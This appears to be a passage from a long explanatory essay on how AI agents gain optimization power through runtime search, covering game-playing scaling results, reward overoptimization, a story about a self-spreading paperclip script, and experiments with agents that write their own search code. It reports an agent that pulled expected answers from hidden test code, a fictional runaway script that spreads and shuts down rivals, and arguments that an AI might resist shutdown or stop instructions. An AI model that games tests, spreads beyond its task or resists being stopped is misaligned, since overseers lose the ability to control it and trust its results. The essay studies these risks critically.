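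Without search, the network came within 90 points of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion, and that version used tree search on 176 graphics processors. The network had learned from its own searches, as AlphaZero's did, so it already contained a good deal of amortized search. Running the search at runtime as well added more than 2,000 points.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training can make up for less search at runtime. The agents played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and varied the size of the tree search when they played. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the runtime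 compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

Jones had thought of runtime compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a runtime search has to handle only one position, while training has to cover them all, which matches the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues. But the search is repeated at every move, so an agent that will play a handful of games needs less total compute if it uses a large search, while one that will play millions needs less if it is trained for longer.

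In the range where training still improved play, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones compared this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. The toy game is a form of best-of-n sampling, so the match suggests that a Hex agent may in effect choose from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, though Jones thought the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that ratings also rise with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

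Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to move as much search as possible into training. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, a search-based engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and a program picks the move with the highest score.

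The result reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site it rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that human players resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Their own tournament between programs gives a better idea of what search contributes:

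| Program | Policy network alone | Network scores the options one move ahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

For both AlphaZero and Leela, 400 simulations of tree search added between 440 and 480 points to the better of the program's two network-only versions. Better training made a similar difference, since Leela without tree search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with tree search. The programs differ in their training and in what they can see of the game's history, so comparing versions of one program (along a row) is safer than comparing different programs (down a column).

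"Without search" needs qualification, because a program that scores thirty legal moves and takes the best is searching one move deep, as Q-learning does. The network may do more than that inside a forward pass. Its strength rose with the number of layers up to about 16, as we would expect if it computed something step by step, but we can't tell from this what it computed.

The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another between moves, and sometimes it drew the game as a result. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network scored its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, which meant that a program designed to play without runtime search still used a little of it.

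### Measuring language models

Tree search also works for language models. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a language model guided a tree search and evaluated the positions itself, without a game engine. In a second design, the model learned to write the search tree as text and then name its move. Search made the model substantially stronger, and it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining closer to the number of positions a human considers.

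*Scale or Reason?* (2025) provides the nearest equivalent outside games to the Hex exchange rate. It compares models trained to reason in writing before they answer with standard models trained to answer directly. The reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as much as standard models of the same size. They were more accurate at equal size, but their advantage was weaker at equal compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a standard model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion and took a fifth as much compute to train. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models came close to, and sometimes reached, the best accuracy available for their compute. These models are small by 2026 standards. Longer text also need not involve search, so the results are better evidence about the value of runtime compute than about the value of comparing options.

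There is probably no single exchange rate for language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gains from runtime compute depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks its answers. The test can also hide these gains. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's score may level off because more work no longer helps, or because the test cut the agent off after a fixed number of turns or minutes. It adds that few studies cover a wide enough range of compute to tell which. A curve of scores across many compute budgets is therefore a much better measure of how strongly a model can optimize than a score at one budget.

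Turning such a curve into bits takes many baseline runs. If the same model solves a task in one of every eight baseline runs, a success counts for at most 3 bits. If its solution to an open-ended problem beats the results of all 1,000 baseline runs, the evaluator can conclude only that it probably achieved about 10 bits or more. Measuring 20 bits directly would take millions of runs, which would be too expensive for a task that lasts a day.

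### When the score is flawed

All these figures take the score at face value. Suppose the dispatcher's app samples routes at random and keeps the quickest, and one route in 10,000 cuts across a school playground. Those routes beat every lawful one on time, so the app picks one whenever it comes up. Let a playground route be worth 0 to the dispatcher, and let a lawful route be worth between 0 and 1 according to its rank for speed. The average worth of the chosen route is then

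$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^n\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The first factor is the chance that no playground route has appeared, and the second is the ordinary gain from taking the best of $n$.

| Routes sampled | Chance of choosing the playground | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | close to 0 |

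The best number of samples is about 100. Beyond that, more search makes the result worse, although the minutes shown in the app keep improving. Someone who tested the app with 100 samples would see the problem about once in a hundred trips and might well call the app safe.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, selected answers with the small models, and checked the chosen answers with the large one. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the large model's score roughly followed

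$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL divergence}},$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how well the small model's ratings guide selection at first and $\beta$ how quickly its errors take over. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, chosen here for illustration, the peak comes at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks, and reinforcement learning against the small models produced a similar rise and fall. For the horizontal axis, Gao and colleagues used the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, which should matter little for answers long enough that samples rarely repeat.

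*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified model where a developer can use compute either for more training data or for drawing more candidates for a reward model to choose from. Drawing more candidates is the better use of compute only when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Sampling more is therefore less promising for hard problems, especially since it is often also difficult to write a reliable score for them.

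Some scores are nearly free of this problem. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so however long an agent searches, the main risk is that someone stated the wrong theorem. Software tests are less reliable, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answers from hidden source code. One proposed safeguard, the quantilizer, picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one.

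How soon a search finds the flaws depends on its method as well as its budget. In the 20-switch example, the program might run faster but produce wrong results when 14 particular switches are on together. Only one random combination in 16,384 has all 14 on, so a best-of-100 search would almost never find one. But if each of the 14 adds a little speed by itself, an agent that tests one switch at a time will turn them all on after 21 tests.

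## Whether an agent must want to optimize harder in order to do so

An agent that can write and run code partly controls the method and budget of its own searches. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from 2022, argues that an agent can use that control without having any ambition of its own. It makes the argument through a story about a language model that has no ambitions.

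### The paperclip script

The model in the story is a text predictor that its developers tuned to give plausible, informative and honest answers. It has no side goal of getting better at answering and keeps no memory between runs. Its longest unbroken computation is one forward pass, which the author equates to roughly ten seconds of human thinking. It has no information about the date or the computer it runs on, and its only evidence that it is a language model is that the prompt introduces it as one.

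A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. The user asks for a better way. This time the model replies with a shell script, a short program of commands for the operating system, which does three things:

1. It sends the model a prompt explaining that the aim is to get the most paperclips by tomorrow and that scripts can query the model, and it requests a list of ideas.
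2. For each idea, it queries the model again for code that would carry the idea out.
3. It runs that code immediately, without showing it to anyone.

The model had no way to know the real command that queries it, so it made one up. The user works out what the script would do, imagines it sending thousands of emails or placing a dozen orders, and doesn't run it.

The essay then considers what might have happened if the user had run the program. It might have crashed, or placed many orders and obtained some paperclips. Or one of the queried copies might have produced a suggestion to keep track of the time left, because nothing was coordinating the copies. In the story, another copy rewrites the parent program to do this, further copies improve the rewrite, and the programs spread across the local cluster using a command they find in the user's history. One branch starts saving results in a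 database, shuts down less organized competing branches and keeps improving. The story ends with everyone dead. The underlying model is no smarter at the end than at the beginning, because all the growth happens in the programs around it.

### The argument step by step

Without the story, the argument has five premises:

1. Training makes a model good at answering many kinds of request, including with code, without giving it an aim of gaining power or resources.
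2. For some requests, one of the best available answers is a program that tries many options.
3. To give that answer, the model has to predict that the program would work, but it doesn't have to want the result.
4. Someone or something runs the program.
5. The running program optimizes more strongly than the model's direct answer would have.

If all five hold, a system can come to optimize harder although the model inside it never had the goal of doing so.

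One commenter attacked the first premise by calling the essay's notion of general skill a fake concept, since no compression program can shrink every possible book. The author soundly replied that this matters only in a world where observations give no information about one another. A more serious doubt is that a model that imitates ordinary text should give ordinary answers, and people who ask online for paperclips do not usually get self-querying scripts. The author accepted a version of this point in the comments, noting that training would heavily penalize a text predictor for odd habits such as copying its own notes forward to preserve a plan. The story relies on its prompt to make an unusual answer more likely, since the prompt describes a smart and helpful respondent and the user has already turned down the ordinary answer. This is plausible for a single clever reply but less so for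 the long chain of them that the runaway version needs.

This doubt mostly no longer applies to current agents, because developers reward them for finishing tasks as well as for imitating text. But the same rewards weaken the other half of the premise, that the model has no aims. This is less obvious for a model trained to succeed at thousands of tasks than for a text predictor.

The second premise depends on the task. Trying more options doesn't help when the model already knows the answer. It does help with paperclips, because any idea that works will do. If each idea independently has a 30% chance of working, the probability that at least one of ten works is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. The original script doesn't search in the strict sense, however, because it carries out the options it generates without scoring them or choosing between them. Selection happens only in the runaway version,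 when one branch records results and shuts down the others.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* concedes the most on the third premise. Its closing paragraph grants that the decision to write code "embodied some core shards of consequentialism", because the model anticipated what the program would achieve and how that bore on its answer. Predicting a result is different from wanting it, and a locksmith can explain how to open a safe without caring what is inside. But if the model weighed several answers and picked the script because it would yield more paperclips, then it did a small runtime search with the user's request as the objective. The premise is therefore more convincing as a claim that the model doesn't need to want anything than as a claim that it doesn't need to plan.

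A related objection is that the request already contained an objective. The user asked for "lots" of paperclips and then for something better, and the script copies that aim into every query. The essay agrees that even the first program had a stated goal. So the argument shows that the user can supply the objective and that neither the user nor the model also needs to aim to optimize harder, but it doesn't show that strong optimization can happen without any objective.

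In 2022 the fourth premise looked like the weak one, because a human had to run the script and the user in the story refused. One commenter replied that somebody would run it, and pointed to a tool that already let people operate their computer's terminal through GPT-3. The author thought GPT-3 was too weak for this to matter, and didn't want readers to conclude only that they should avoid running a model's code. Four years later, agents routinely run code they have written, including search programs.

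The fifth premise has a modest reading and a runaway reading. On the modest reading, the program makes more attempts than the model would have made alone. This is easy to accept, and escalation without a goal requires nothing more. The runaway reading needs working code at every stage, and the author admits that errors pile up and that many branches would waste effort by duplicating each other. Commenters asked how one branch could shut down the others. The author answered that all branches run with the same permissions, so any of them can end the rest. Another commenter asked why a model with no concept of itself would start thinking about its role in a larger agent. The author replied that the programs write the prompts, and a prompt can state that the model is one part of a large computation, which a competent reply then has to take into account. These answers show that the runaway version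 is possible, but not that it is likely, and ordinary limits on permissions would prevent one branch from shutting down the others.

### Whether agency and strength are independent

A commenter summarized the essay as claiming that agency is "orthogonal" to optimization power, so that a system could have a lot of either with little of the other. The author called this a reasonable takeaway. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author gave the examples of a dog, which is an agent but not a dangerous one, and a nuclear weapon, which is highly optimized for its purpose but isn't an agent.

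On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a critic called the claim of independence "clearly false for any reasonable definitions" of the two terms. The critic argued mainly that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan as well as beforehand, so the picture of a clever planner handing a finished plan to a simple executor is misleading. The critic also complained that the essay reads more like a story than an argument. The author replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time, and that being able to think of a good next action is different from being an agent that takes it.

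The critic is right about whole systems. Suppose a courier's route has 20 junctions, each with a 5% chance of a surprise such as a closed street. A list of turns written the night before has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of working for the whole trip. A courier who looks at the road and replans will arrive almost every day. By any measure based on results, observing and acting make optimization stronger. The nuclear weapon is also a poor counterexample, because its designers did the optimizing in advance, as with the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues discuss.

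Still, the author needs only the weaker claim that one part of a system can supply good ideas and another part can act on them without either part needing ambition. In an ordinary agent, the model supplies the ideas and the scaffold acts on them.

### Four meanings of "a goal to optimize harder"

People who disagree about whether the paperclip model had a goal may be using the word differently. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program's tests pass, and it starts twenty subagents where one would do. There are at least four possible explanations:

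1. *A standing objective.* The model's weights contain an aim that persists from task to task, and more optimization is a means to it. For example, an agent that cared about its overall record of success would spend heavily on any task that counted towards the record.
2. *Reasoning about the task.* During this session, the model works out that twenty attempts are more likely to pass the tests than one. It had no such aim before the task and has none afterwards.
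3. *A trained habit.* Training rewarded delegation on tasks that looked like this one, and now failing tests trigger it, as a barrier triggers the courier's habit of opening the route app.
4. *An external objective.* The prompt, or a program that the model started, contains an instruction such as "keep trying until the score stops improving", and the loop does the escalating.

The paperclip model reasons about the task, if only a little, and then creates an external objective by writing the script. Nothing in the story requires a standing objective. The four explanations lead to different predictions:

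| Source of the escalation | Extra effort becomes costly | The target is already met | Someone tells the agent to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing objective | Cuts back only if the cost hurts that objective | Continues if more effort still serves the objective | Stops if that serves the objective, or if a stronger aim favours obeying; otherwise may resist |
| Reasoning about the task | Cuts back when the cost exceeds the expected gain | Stops once it notices | Stops, because the assignment has changed |
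| Trained habit | Changes little, unless training linked signs of cost to restraint | Continues while the trigger is present | Stops if training taught it to; may start again at the next trigger |
| External objective | Changes only if the prompt or program counts the cost | Continues unless the prompt or program checks for success | The model may stop, but a program it started runs until something ends it |

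To see how cost separates them, suppose another attempt has a 30% chance of producing a result worth $10 to the user, so it is worth $3 on average. An agent that reasons about the task and counts the user's money as part of it will make the attempt at a price of $2 but not at $4. An agent acting from a habit that ignores prices will make it either way, and so will one run by a loop that doesn't take price into account. An agent with a standing objective might also make the attempt at either price, if the user pays and the spending doesn't set back the agent's own aim.

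Outcome devaluation, a test used in psychology, is much like the second column. An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food and then makes the food worthless, for example by letting the animal eat until it is full. If the animal stops pressing, it was acting to get the food, and if it carries on, it was acting from habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a version for AI agents. With the coding agent, a tester could repair the program beforehand and count how many subagents the agent still starts. Starting one to confirm that the tests pass would be reasonable, but starting twenty would suggest a habit, or a loop that never checks whether it has finished.

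An instruction to stop is the hardest test to interpret. If the paperclip model had agreed to stop, the script would have kept running, just as subagents continue when their orchestrator stops writing. An agent that would accept a modest result can even start a program that stops only at the maximum. An agent that reasons about the task may also mistake the instruction for another obstacle to finishing. It would then behave for the rest of that session much as if it had a standing objective.

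No single test is enough, because different explanations can predict the same behaviour. An agent with a standing objective might obey an instruction to stop to avoid retraining, and an agent acting from well-trained habit might respond sensibly to prices. Schulz and Scheuber recommend naming the rival explanations in advance and then choosing an intervention for which they predict different results. Their example comes from experiments in which dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades the accepted explanation was that the animals had learned that nothing they did made a difference. A rival explanation was that passivity is the natural response to long shocks, and that animals learn to suppress it when they have control. Both explanations fitted every shock experiment until Amat and colleagues silenced the brain region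 thought to do the suppressing in rats that could end their shocks. The rats still learned to end them, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation.

Language models allow a simpler intervention, which Schulz and Scheuber call a fresh start. The tester opens a new conversation with nothing carried over, which removes the influence of the earlier text and leaves the weights unchanged. If an agent stops escalating after a fresh start with a neutral prompt, the cause was probably in the text. If it continues, a habit or a standing objective is more likely. The tester also has to delete any memory file the agent reads at the start of each session, because an objective could survive there too. To tell a habit from a standing objective, the tester can then block the usual way of escalating. A habit should fail when its trigger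 or tool is missing, whereas an agent with an objective has a reason to look for another way. Experiments with current agents have begun to test some of these predictions.

The four sources can also occur together. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk through text mazes one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If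 so, the agent wastes a small amount of effort because of a trained habit.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for signs that the same model was tracking its goal, by training small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe labelled the goal's cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, though it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the model's activity contained information about the goal's location and the agent's next move, even though a useless key could distract the agent. This doesn't establish that the model used the information. When the researchers altered the activity, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The goal also came from the prompt,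 so finding it inside the model is no evidence of a standing objective.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. Tests of behaviour depend on how the tester defines goals and agents, and tests of internal activity depend on how the tester interprets that activity. Both kinds of test also assume that someone can list the candidate goals. If a model had a standing objective that nobody listed, its effects could easily look like random error.

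### The case that persistence needs a goal

A habit or a moment's reasoning explains a short burst of extra effort better than it explains sustained effort. Suppose an agent's job crashes. The agent reruns it, then rewrites it to use less memory, then requests a larger machine, and finally splits the work across ten small ones. These steps have little in common except that they all serve to get the job done. If they came from a collection of habits, the agent would need a suitable habit for each obstacle, and it would be a coincidence if all those habits served the same result.

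Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an agent that reliably finishes long projects must have something that keeps turning it back towards the same target. Long projects run into too many surprises to plan for all of them in advance. If a project involves ten experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, branches. The agent therefore has to decide what to do as the results come in, and if each obstacle sent it towards a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.

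Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings or about how the system works inside. Soares gives the example of a blender. We would not say that it wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares considers the link between the ability to do long tasks and wanting almost a tautology, and expects the two to grow together. Soares and Yudkowsky later restated the view in *Resources for Chapter 3*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and added that a capable AI will behave as though it wants things by anticipating obstacles as well as adapting to them.

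Soares also claims, with admittedly less support, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. If an AI similarly ends up with a target nobody intended and is very good at getting past obstacles, an attempt to shut it down is another obstacle for it to get past.

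When Soares wrote this, language models were poor at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and he presented these as the same fact. Agents now work for days and recover from many setbacks. By the behaviourist definition, they want things at least while they are working. This fits Soares's expectation that wanting and ability at long tasks would increase together, but the definition is so close to a description of success on long tasks that this result was almost guaranteed. The definition leaves open where the target is stored.

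In the paperclip story, the goal is in the prompt. The script starts every query with the same sentence about getting the most paperclips, and without that sentence the copies would have no common purpose. Both essays can therefore be right, because sustained escalation needs something that tracks a target, and a line of text can be enough. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. It proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it receives goals as input and comes within a set margin of the best possible performance on a wide enough range of simple goals. The proof applies to environments that the agent can fully observe. It shows that general competence requires knowledge of consequences in the weights, but the goal can come from outside.

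It matters whether a model's target exists only in the prompt, because a user who replaces the prompt then replaces the target too. If a model works hard to achieve something under one prompt, and just as hard to prevent it under another, then neither outcome is the model's own objective. The argument about shutdown depends on a stronger condition than behaviourist wanting, namely that the target survives a change of prompt or that the agent ranks it above an instruction to stop. A reviewer commenting under Soares's essay adds that an AI, like a person, can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that it may choose integrity when the two conflict. The reviewer objects that Soares doesn't discuss this or other grounds for hope.

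A good reply on Soares's behalf is that training on long tasks rewards an agent for getting past all kinds of obstacles, and a reward for finishing doesn't by itself distinguish a crashed server from a missing permission. The agent may learn a general habit of persistence and apply it to whatever target its prompt supplies. Such an agent would keep turning back towards its target as Soares describes, and might try to get around a refusal, without having a standing objective or ever aiming to optimize harder. A fresh start would remove the target but not the persistence. A developer could search the model for a hidden ambition and correctly find none, yet the agent might still treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle if its training never taught it the difference.

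## Agents that write and run their own optimization code

With a few more lines, the script in the paperclip story could score its ideas and keep only the best, which would make it a runtime search. Programs that do this are common in published code, so a language model can write one from learned patterns, without comparing any options itself.

### Thirty jobs on four machines

Suppose a user asks an agent to assign 30 jobs to four identical machines, A to D, so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. The jobs take these numbers of minutes:

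47, 12, 33, 25, 58, 19, 41, 8, 36, 22, 53, 15, 29, 44, 10, 61, 27, 38, 17, 50, 31, 6, 42, 23, 55, 14, 35, 20, 48, 21

There are $4^{30}$ possible schedules, or about $10^{18}$. A model that answers directly might go down the list and give each job to the machine with the least work so far. The rule is sensible, but it never compares two complete schedules. Machine B finishes last, after 251 minutes.

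The agent could write a program instead, and it would first have to put the objective into code. If $s(j)$ is the machine that gets job $j$, and $p_j$ is the length of the job, the finishing time is

$$T(s)=\max_{m}\sum_{j:\,s(j)=m}p_j.$$

A *local search* starts from the direct answer and improves it in rounds:

1. It lists every schedule that differs from the current one by moving one job or swapping two. Here there are 90 moves and 332 swaps.
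2. It computes $T$ for each of these 422 schedules.
3. It adopts the best one if that finishes earlier than the current schedule.
4. It repeats these steps until no single change helps.

In the first round, the best change is to swap B's 48-minute job with C's 35-minute job, which cuts the finishing time to 238 minutes. Several swaps tie in the second round, and a program that tries long jobs first will swap B's 58 with A's 55, giving 237. In the third round it swaps C's 33 with A's 31 and reaches 235.

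| Machine | Direct answer | Total | After three swaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47, 36, 44, 17, 31, 55 | 230 | 47, 36, 44, 17, 33, 58 | 235 |
| B | 12, 58, 53, 38, 42, 48 | 251 | 12, 55, 53, 38, 42, 35 | 235 |
| C | 33, 41, 15, 10, 61, 6, 23, 35 | 224 | 31, 41, 15, 10, 61, 6, 23, 48 | 235 |
| D | 25, 19, 8, 22, 29, 27, 50, 14, 20, 21 | 235 | unchanged | 235 |

The jobs add up to 940 minutes, so four machines need at least 940/4 = 235 minutes. The program found a schedule that takes exactly 235 minutes, the shortest possible, after checking 1,266 schedules.

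Local search can also get stuck at a schedule that no single change improves. The agent can avoid this by passing the problem to a *solver*, an existing program that searches problems written in a standard form. Let $x_{jm}$ be 1 if job $j$ runs on machine $m$, and 0 otherwise. The agent then only has to write

$$\min T\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m x_{jm}=1\ \text{for every job } j,\qquad \sum_j p_j x_{jm}\le T\ \text{for every machine } m.$$

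The first condition puts every job on exactly one machine, and the second makes $T$ at least as large as every machine's total. Given enough time, the solver finds the best schedule and proves it is the best, even when simple division isn't enough to prove it.

The computer adds the totals exactly and can run a loop a billion times, though the model itself gets no better at arithmetic. Checking the same 1,266 schedules in writing, at 50 tokens each, would take the model about 63,000 tokens. That would cost about $2.50 at Claude Fable 5.2's price, and one wrong sum could spoil everything after it. A 400-token program costs less than two cents and works unchanged for 300 jobs. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) explains that simulating a long search in words uses up the model's context and makes errors more likely. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran,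 Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method in which models proposed solutions themselves and improved them from feedback. Its performance declined beyond about 20 variables, whereas the survey reports that solvers can handle millions.

### Who supplies the loop and the objective

Researchers had language models write optimization code well before agents did so in everyday work. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, the Self-Taught Optimizer and Self-Programmed Execution differ in how much of the program people supply:

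| System | Who supplies the loop | Who supplies the objective |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | People | People |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The model, starting from a version that people wrote | People |
| Self-Programmed Execution | The model | The model, working from the user's task |

FunSearch, published in 2024, keeps a collection of programs. A language model writes variations on them, and FunSearch scores each variation with a fixed test and keeps the good ones. The model doesn't control how long the search runs or what counts as success. According to Peran and colleagues, FunSearch found rules for packing items into bins that beat the classical rules, and constructed large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. Only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set FunSearch became known for, so someone repeating the experiment should expect to need about 35 runs per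 success.

AlphaEvolve (2025) used the same idea on a larger scale. A fast model wrote most of the candidates, and a stronger one wrote the changes where quality mattered most. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that Google deployed in Borg, its system for assigning jobs to machines, and a 23% speedup for one of the programs used to train Gemini. The scheduling rule is an amortized policy, because the search is over and the rule now assigns jobs without calling a language model.

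The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2023, let the model control the search method. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the optimizer as a program for improving programs that runs on its own source code. People still decided how to score the results.

Ordinary coding agents now work under a similar division of labour. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code records of people playing a word game and told each agent which metric to optimize. The agent then explored the data, chose which statistical models to try and submitted a script. Since 2023, language models have also written the objectives. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites Eureka, a system in which a model wrote and refined the reward code used to train robots, including for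 tasks that need dexterous hands.

### Self-Programmed Execution

O'Connor's design removes the loop that an ordinary scaffold manages. The scaffold only runs whatever the model writes as a program, and there is a next turn only if that program calls the model:

$$\text{self-call}(\textit{prefix}) = \text{eval}\big(\text{complete}(\textit{prefix})\big).$$

Here "complete" has the model continue a text, and "eval" runs the result as code. The program the model writes therefore determines what the model sees next, which tool results to keep, how many more calls to make and when to stop.

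O'Connor also defines precisely what it means to have no fixed loop. An agent system consists of a set of states, a function that gives the text the model sees in each state, and a function that turns the model's output into the next state. With an ordinary scaffold, the model can't reach some states whatever it writes. For example, the scaffold may always include the earlier conversation in the next turn. From a self-programmed state, the model can move in one step to a copy of any state in the system, and it couldn't tell the copy from the original. O'Connor proves that running the model's output as a program is enough to create such a state. The model could therefore rebuild any computable scaffold by writing it. A programmer could also write any program that the model writes, so the design changes only who is responsible for the program.

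It is awkward for the model's output to serve as both its notes and its code. If the text for the second turn includes the program from the first, running that text would repeat the old actions, such as sending an email. O'Connor wrote a programming language, SPELL, that avoids this by carrying out only the last instruction that affects the outside world. Earlier ones stay in the text as a record.

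O'Connor tested six models that had no training in SPELL and had to learn it from the prompt. Each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks. In a larger Terminal-Bench comparison at high effort, GPT-5.4 solved 40 of 80 tasks in SPELL and 43 in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which cost about twice as much. At medium effort, SPELL used 7 million tokens and Codex 51 million, partly because the SPELL programs discarded old tool results, which the prompt had encouraged. On AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, GPT-5.4 did much worse in SPELL, completing 42% of the tasks compared with 63% in Codex.

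The models were free to write elaborate searches but mostly rebuilt the ordinary loop, with one call to themselves per turn. To test whether they were able to write more complicated programs, O'Connor gave GPT-5.4 three games that required them. In one, the program had to collect sealed bids from three calls to the model and pick the highest, which is best-of-n sampling with $n=3$. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all eight trials of this game, seven of eight trials of running a game of twenty questions, and only four of eight trials of passing a sentence through a chain of rephrasings. On a harder version, in which the calls run in parallel, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.

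These models can write programs that organize their own search, but they seldom do so on ordinary tasks. O'Connor expects that training could change this, though nobody had yet trained a model for SPELL. The experiments also do not settle whether a model would invent better strategies than human designers, or whether the freedom to organize its own search would help it more on longer tasks.

### How often agents write searches, and what they gain

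No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often agents write search code or call a solver unprompted in everyday work. Several benchmarks come close, but most use problems well suited to code.

For *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 logic problems with too many possibilities to list in text. Seven models first answered directly, then tried again in a sandbox where they could write code and import solvers. Claude Opus 5 rose from 16% correct to 56%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 14% to 40%. Every model gained at least 17 percentage points. Search programs probably explain much of the gain, but some of it may come from the extra turns, since models could work over many turns in the sandbox but answered directly in a single call.

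In the attempts that left saved code, five of the seven models wrote plain Python 78% to 89% of the time. These programs commonly listed candidate answers and filtered them with handwritten rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that imported a solver about half the time. When Zhang and colleagues added a library for logic problems and its manual, every model used solvers more often, by 19 to 45 percentage points, so an agent's choice of search method depends partly on which tools are available. Accuracy rose for five models and fell for two.

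Agents can also search more selectively. In *Codoku*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in the blanks of a program so that it would produce a given output by a given path. Even the small puzzles have about $10^{72}$ possible fillings, too many to try. The agents could use any tool. Depending on the model and puzzle size, they worked out values algebraically in 14% to 67% of successful runs and used a solver in at most 15%. When agents wrote a search, they usually limited it to a few values that their reasoning had left open. Li and colleagues identified these strategies from keywords, and only in successful runs, so the figures are rough.

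Agents often don't write code for easier tasks. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday product tasks, models with access to code execution used it mainly on the most demanding tasks. That code mostly combined many tool calls into one script, which saves turns but isn't a search. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of maths problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, but the problems had been chosen to encourage it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a trained model used code more often to explore, such as by enumerating possibilities, than to do exact arithmetic. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a common pattern in which the model first reduces an abstract problem to a smaller one, then writes a search to solve it.

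### Mistakes in the objective

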